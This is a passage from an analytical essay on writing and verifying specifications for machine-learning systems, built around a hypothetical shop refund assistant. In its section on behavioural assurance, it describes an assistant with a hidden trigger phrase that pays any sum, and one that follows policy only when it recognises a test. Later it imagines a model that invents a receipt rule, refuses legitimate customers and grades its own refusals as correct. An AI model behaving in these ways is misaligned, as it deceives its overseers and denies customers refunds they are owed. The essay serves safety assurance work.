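The shop starts from what could go wrong. The assistant might pay a fraudster who bought nothing, pay the same refund twice, turn away a customer with a legal right to a refund, or reveal one customer's order to another. Each hazard leads to a safety requirement. For example, nobody may receive more in refunds for an order than they paid for it. People who know about fraud, consumer law and the shop's accounts can write this layer without knowing what kind of software will do the job.

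The requirements on behaviour are more specific. The assistant may refund up to £50 on its own once the shop's records show that the item has come back. For larger sums, a manager must also have recorded an approval in the payment system. The assistant must not accept a customer's word that a manager has approved, and it must tell anyone it refuses how to appeal. The shop could borrow two general principles from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026): an agent should act only within a scope agreed with the user, as a consultant does, and should prefer reversible actions. A refund is hard to reverse once the customer has spent the money, which is a reason to keep the limit low.

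A requirement on the mechanism might start from the formula

Pay = Returned ∧ ¬Refunded ∧ (Small ∨ Approved),

where each term is true or false, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". As a rule about behaviour, the formula fixes only when the assistant pays. As a requirement on mechanism, it also obliges the assistant to represent these four facts, take them from the shop's records, and base the decision on nothing else.

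Analysts who recovered a design from the finished assistant could then compare it with all three layers:

| Layer | What the shop wrote | A conflicting finding in the recovered design |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards and safety requirements | Nobody receives more than they paid | Nothing in the mechanism keeps track of earlier refunds |
| Behaviour | A customer's claim of approval does not count | One feature responds equally to recorded approvals and to customers' claims of approval |
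| Mechanism | The decision depends only on the four recorded facts | A feature for angry language makes payment more likely |

The missing record of earlier refunds may be harmless if the payment system blocks second payments, so engineers would have to look at the whole product. They would also have to test whether the confusion about approvals ever leads to a wrong payment. The angry-language feature breaks the mechanism requirement even if no test has produced a wrong payment. But if the shop had not written down its requirements, the analysts could describe that feature perfectly and still not know whether it was a fault, because some shops might want to give upset customers the benefit of the doubt.

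### Where the content could come from

A shop with years of refund records might hope to use them instead of writing everything from scratch. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* proposes something similar, using test data as the requirements specification. The people who commission a model decide which conditions the test data should cover, in what proportions, and how well the model must do in each. In the paper's driving example, the data is 40 per cent fine days, 30 per cent fine nights, 20 per cent rainy days and 10 per cent rainy nights. On fine days, when there are many pedestrians, the model must recognise 90 per cent of pedestrians and 80 per cent of vehicles. On fine nights, it must recognise 85 per cent of each.

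The paper treats training data as an indirect design specification, because engineers can choose the examples that shape the weights. It describes the lack of a direct design as "essential and unavoidable", because good models depend on learning more parameters than anyone could specify.

Test data is a fairly independent standard if people choose it according to what the system is needed to do. More often, developers split one collection into training and test data, so both have the same gaps. If the shop's staff used to give in to customers who shouted, an assistant trained on the old records would learn to do the same, and this would count as correct when tested against those records. The shop would do better to write test cases from its refund policy, including some for situations that have never come up. A list of hazards from elsewhere can also help to find gaps. Computer vision researchers,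 for example, have catalogued 1,469 risks that a team can compare with its test images. Even good test cases specify only the right outcomes for the situations they describe, not a mechanism for producing them.

A neural network sometimes replaces an older program that people already trust. In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) derive specifications from such programs with a method called SpecTRA. They applied it to networks that choose the picture quality of streamed video and to others that control how fast a computer sends data. One of the rate-control networks kept cutting its sending rate to the minimum although the connection was excellent.

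SpecTRA takes recorded decisions from several older programs and groups similar situations together. Each specification has the form

if *l*ᵢ ≤ *x*ᵢ ≤ *r*ᵢ for every *i*, then *y* must be in *Y*,

where the *x*ᵢ are measurements such as recent download speed, *l*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ are the limits of the group, and *y* is the network's decision. The set *Y* contains every decision that any of the older programs made in that group. Chaudhary and colleagues use several programs to avoid copying the weaknesses of one. This works if at least one program decided well, but if all of them made the same mistake, the specification forbids the right decision. The specifications exposed previously unknown weaknesses in the networks, but Chaudhary and colleagues offer them as guidance instead of strict requirements, partly so that a network can outperform the programs it replaces. The refund shop could use an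 old program that approved or declined requests by fixed rules as a reference for payments. It would have no reference for the conversation, because the old program never held one.

Sometimes the hard part of a requirement is recognising the thing it mentions. A self-driving car must slow down when a stop sign appears, but nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore train a second network, which they call a specification network, only to recognise stop signs. If *g* is this network and *f* is the one that drives the car, the requirement becomes

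if *g*(*x*) = "yes", then *f*(*x*) = "decelerate".

A verifier can search for images that break the rule. Xie and colleagues built theirs on Marabou, the verifier that Geng and colleagues used for handwritten digits. Geng and colleagues took their terms from the network under test, but Xie and colleagues say it is crucial to train the specification network on different data, to avoid systematic errors. They also recommend giving it a different architecture, and suggest that regulators or testing organisations could supply such networks.

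The pedestrian team's detector may not have a feature for a seated figure above wheels, so the team could use this method to substitute a separate wheelchair detector. But if both networks had learned only from photographs of manual wheelchairs, both might miss someone in a powered one, and the verifier would find no violation. When the verifier does find a violation, a person has to look at the image, because the specification network may be the one that is wrong.

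### What published behaviour documents settle

Two leading developers publish documents on how their general-purpose models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its model Claude. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the version of 29 October 2026, which is organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

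Both documents fix some limits and priorities. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the constitution includes hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. The Model Spec's chain of command ranks OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. Under this ranking, a customer cannot get the refund assistant to override the shop's £50 limit, but the shop still has to set that limit.

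The documents leave much to the model's judgement. Azar reports that Anthropic has moved from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles, and OpenAI wants its models to judge well in situations that their instructions do not address. If a customer returns a kettle two days late because she was in hospital, care for her seems to favour a refund, but faithfulness to the shop's instructions seems to count against one. Worked examples could settle such cases, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", which do not show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about whether a reply conforms to the documents.

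Neither document provides a design for the model's internals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", and says OpenAI tries to leave out technical details that may change while the desired behaviour stays the same. Anthropic's document covers values, which sound more internal than behaviour, but a value such as honesty does not specify any particular feature or circuit. Analysts with a complete recovered design could look for mechanisms that would lead to forbidden behaviour, but they would have no intended circuits to compare with the real ones.

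Whether these documents are specifications depends on what the companies do when a model doesn't match them. OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. If training teaches a model to act against the Spec, OpenAI considers it a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec. When it changes the Spec only to fit the model, it is using the Spec as a description. Anthropic calls its constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and promises to be open about departures from it, so it can leave the text unchanged when Claude doesn't match it.

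### Two cases where the design came first

Researchers have checked trained networks against complete designs that existed beforehand. One example involves ACAS X, the newest of the systems that tell pilots how to avoid a collision. It relies on a table that engineers computed from a mathematical model of encounters between aircraft. Even a reduced version of the table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, but a current flight computer has about half a gigabyte. Engineers have tried to compress the table into neural networks so that it takes less memory, although a wrong answer could send a pilot towards the other aircraft.

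Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, worked with two simplified open-source systems, one for turning and one for climbing or descending. They trained 40 small networks for the first system and 9 for the second, then compared every network with the table at every point on a grid of possible situations:

| | Turning | Climbing or descending |
|---|---|---|
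| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points where the network agrees with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Combined size of networks and stored corrections | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The networks were wrong at roughly 7,500 points in the turning system and more than 800,000 in the other. Christensen and colleagues stored the right answers for these points in a small correction table, which the system checks before running the network. The combined system therefore matches the original table at every grid point. A worse network would only need a larger correction table. The researchers trained and tested the networks on the same points, which is reasonable because the aim was to reproduce a finite table.

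This check needs no recovered design, and it isn't circular, because the table existed before the networks and takes precedence over them. But the guarantee covers only the grid points. In flight, the system rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point, and nobody has proved that the advice is right between grid points. An earlier method proved agreement over whole regions between grid points, but only for a much smaller set of situations. The simplified turning system also fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full version would have about 1.2 billion points per network. Even a perfect match with the table does not show that the table gives safe advice.

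The refund assistant has no such table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words, and most conversations are longer. People would also have to decide the right reply to each one.

Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, a 2026 conference paper, checked the mechanism as well as the answers. Their networks learned to add 1 to a binary number. Theorists had already written a short logical program for this task that a two-layer transformer could carry out. At each position *k*, the program does the following:

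1. It retrieves the input bit *b*ₖ.
2. It works out the carry *c*ₖ, which is 1 if every bit to the right is 1 and otherwise 0. The last position has no bits to its right, and its carry is always 1.
3. It outputs *b*ₖ ⊕ *c*ₖ.

For 1011, the binary form of 11, the carries are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the output is 1100, which is 12.

Lu and colleagues turned the program into a causal model, which predicts how the output should change if one of the three values changes. They trained transformers with about 404,000 parameters on examples of the task, without giving them the program. They used causal abstraction to test for each value. For example, they copied the activity that seemed to hold the carry from a run on one number into a run on another. A score of 1 means the output always changed as the causal model predicted, and chance would give 0.5.

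The networks added correctly every time. On 16-bit numbers they scored 0.98 for retrieving the bit, 0.96 for the carry and 0.97 for the output, and each value appeared most clearly in the part of the network where the program implied it should be. An untrained network scored about 0.5 on all three. When the researchers replaced ⊕ in the causal model with "and" or "or", the output score fell to 0.52 and 0.54 respectively. These controls matter because Sutter and colleagues proved that a complicated enough translation can match any network to any algorithm. Lu and colleagues also restricted the translation by allowing each value only a single direction in the network's activity.

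In one control, the causal model had the wrong final step, yet the scores for the bit and the carry stayed at 0.98 and 0.96. This is puzzling because the paper defines the score as a comparison of final outputs, so a wrong final step should have lowered these scores too. The score for the output step and the untrained networks are therefore the more convincing controls.

The check is not circular, because the program did not come from the networks. But Lu and colleagues used the program mainly as a hypothesis about what training produces. If a network had scored badly but added correctly, they would have learned that it used another method, and they would have had no reason to repair it. An engineer could turn the program into a specification by rejecting any network that scored below 0.95, the threshold in the paper. The engineer would have to justify that choice, because almost all of the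 paper's results would fail at a threshold of 0.99, even though the networks gave no wrong answers.

In principle, the shop could test its payment formula in the same way. Engineers would copy the assistant's representation of "Approved" from one conversation into another and check whether the decision changed only for returned, unrefunded items above £50. This would work best if the assistant represented each fact in a separate direction, but Lu and colleagues say it is an open question whether larger networks that do many tasks are structured this way. The formula also covers only a small part of the assistant's work, which includes tasks for which nobody has a logical program, such as judging whether a customer's story about a broken kettle is plausible.

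### Whether anyone needs to specify the mechanism

The network that added numbers with waves is a good argument against specifying mechanisms. If its developers had insisted on ordinary addition and wrapping around, they would have rejected a network that got the right remainders, without benefiting anyone who used the answers. Likewise, the refund assistant affects customers and shops through what it does. On this view, the shop should state when the assistant must and must not pay, test it thoroughly, and leave the method to training.

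Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose the assistant pays any sum when a message contains a certain phrase, and otherwise follows the policy. Unless a tester happens to use the phrase, this assistant will get the same results as one that always follows the policy. So will an assistant that recognises tests and follows the policy only during them. A pass therefore does not make it more likely that the assistant is sound rather than one of these two kinds.

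Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments for governing AI. They conclude that governments increasingly want evidence about hidden objectives and loss of control, while independent testers mostly have access only to a model's behaviour. They accept that behavioural tests are often enough for narrower claims, such as the claim that a model has a certain ability or keeps bias within a stated limit.

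Defenders of behavioural testing can reply that aviation and medicine already rely on tests, probabilities and structured safety arguments. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand the possible failures better in those fields, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions a product will meet. A general-purpose model has no comparable limits.

Another reply is that engineers can limit the damage without knowing the model's objectives. The payment system could refuse any transfer above £50 that the assistant requests without a recorded approval. Seth and Sankarapu regard such controls as useful but say they address a different question, because the protection lasts only as long as the control works. Limiting the damage may matter most to a shop worried about large losses, but it would not satisfy a regulator who had asked whether the model has a hidden objective.

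Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that evidence from inside the model may be just as fragile. They would therefore ask for three kinds of evidence about the same claim: a probe must detect the relevant property from the model's internal activity, an intervention must show which components the behaviour depends on, and a comparison must show that this structure appeared during safety training. An independent body would set minimum scores in advance. They propose a voluntary trial because the methods are immature, and say governments should ask developers to give evidence for less ambitious claims if testers cannot reproduce the evidence.

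The trial that Seth and Sankarapu propose covers claims that a model "reliably" does something testers can check on examples, such as refusing to help someone make a biological weapon. It doesn't address the hardest part of their argument, because testers cannot collect examples of a hidden objective that nobody has thought of. Even for planted objectives, audits have given mixed evidence on whether internal tools help. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if, within two or three years, behavioural tests routinely caught hidden objectives before release, or if internal evidence proved no better than well-designed behavioural tests.

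The argument is stronger as a claim about evidence than as a claim about requirements. "Never pay more than £50 without a recorded approval, whatever the message" is a requirement on behaviour, and the assistant with the secret phrase violates it. Tests cannot show that the assistant meets this requirement for every message, so engineers may have to examine the mechanism. They can do so without requiring a particular mechanism, as Gross and colleagues did in their proofs about small transformers. OpenAI also warns that a model can produce the right outputs in training "for unintended reasons" and then behave differently in new situations, which is another reason to examine the mechanism.

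Some requirements seem to be about the model's internals but are easy to state and test as behaviour. To check that the assistant ignores customers' names, a tester can change the name in a conversation and see whether the decision changes. The shop needs a requirement on the mechanism itself when it cannot describe the danger as behaviour, as with a concealed objective that might lead to harm in circumstances nobody has foreseen. It may also want one if it has promised customers that certain information plays no part in decisions, since behavioural tests cover only the cases that testers try.

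### Degrees of independence

Different authors, data and methods each make a reference more independent of the assistant, but the two may still share sources of error. Two employees may misunderstand consumer law in the same way, two collections of refund cases may both leave out customers who do not write in English, and a set of fixed rules may follow the same outdated policy as a neural network.

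| Reference for the refund assistant | What it shares with the assistant | A mistake it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| An exact design recovered from the assistant | Everything the assistant does | Any mistake |
| Rules drafted by the assistant | Its training | A false belief about refunds in the training text |
| Past cases held back from training | The staff decisions it learned from | Giving in to customers who shout |
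| The shop's old refund program | The shop's written policy | An error in the policy |
| Rules that a lawyer wrote from the statute | Very little | A need the law does not cover |

The table's order is only rough, because a reference may be independent for one kind of mistake but not for another. The old refund program ignores customers' tone, so it is excellent for catching a model that is more generous to angry customers, but it is useless for finding errors in the policy it implements. Partial independence can also be worth less than it seems, as the earlier calculation with shared defects showed.

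If the shop asks the assistant to draft the assistant's specification, the draft will reflect whatever the assistant has learned. For example, it may have learned from online discussions that customers need a receipt, although the law accepts other proof of purchase. It will then write a rule requiring receipts, refuse customers without them, and pass when its behavior is compared with the draft. A lawyer can restore some independence by checking each rule against the statute, which adds much more than judging whether the draft seems sensible. Missing rules are harder to notice, so the lawyer should list the hazards before reading the draft.

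Letting the model grade its own behaviour can cause the same problem even if people wrote the rules. Suppose a lawyer writes that customers must show "reasonable proof of purchase". The assistant refuses a bank statement, then grades the refusal as correct because it interprets "reasonable" the same way both times. Using a different model as the grader may not help much if both models were trained on similar text. A better check is to have people grade a sample of the replies without seeing the model's grades, paying special attention to refusals.

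Published behaviour documents are not always independent of the models either. Anthropic says that several Claude models contributed to the constitution, as did many people inside and outside the company. The constitution is still not a recovered design, because the people responsible for Claude chose to adopt it. But if a Claude model suggested a rule because of a mistake, and nobody checked the rule against anything else, a newer Claude model may make the same mistake. According to Azar, Anthropic also uses the constitution to create training data and to rank responses. If Claude models ranked the responses and later judged whether the trained model complied, a shared misreading of the text could go unnoticed at both stages.

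An independent specification can also be wrong where the model is right. Suppose the shop's lawyer and accountant write, without consulting any model, that refunds must go to the card the customer used, but some customers have since closed that account. An assistant that offers these customers a bank transfer violates the specification, and engineers who trusted the specification would train it to send the money to the closed accounts instead.

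More verification would not reveal this mistake, because the bank transfer would count as a fault in every comparison with the specification. The shop needs validation, which might include a trial with real customers, a study of complaints, and a review by people who handle failed payments. If these show that some customers never receive their money, the shop should change the specification. The change would be proper even though it brings the specification closer to what the assistant already does, because the reason for it comes from the customers.
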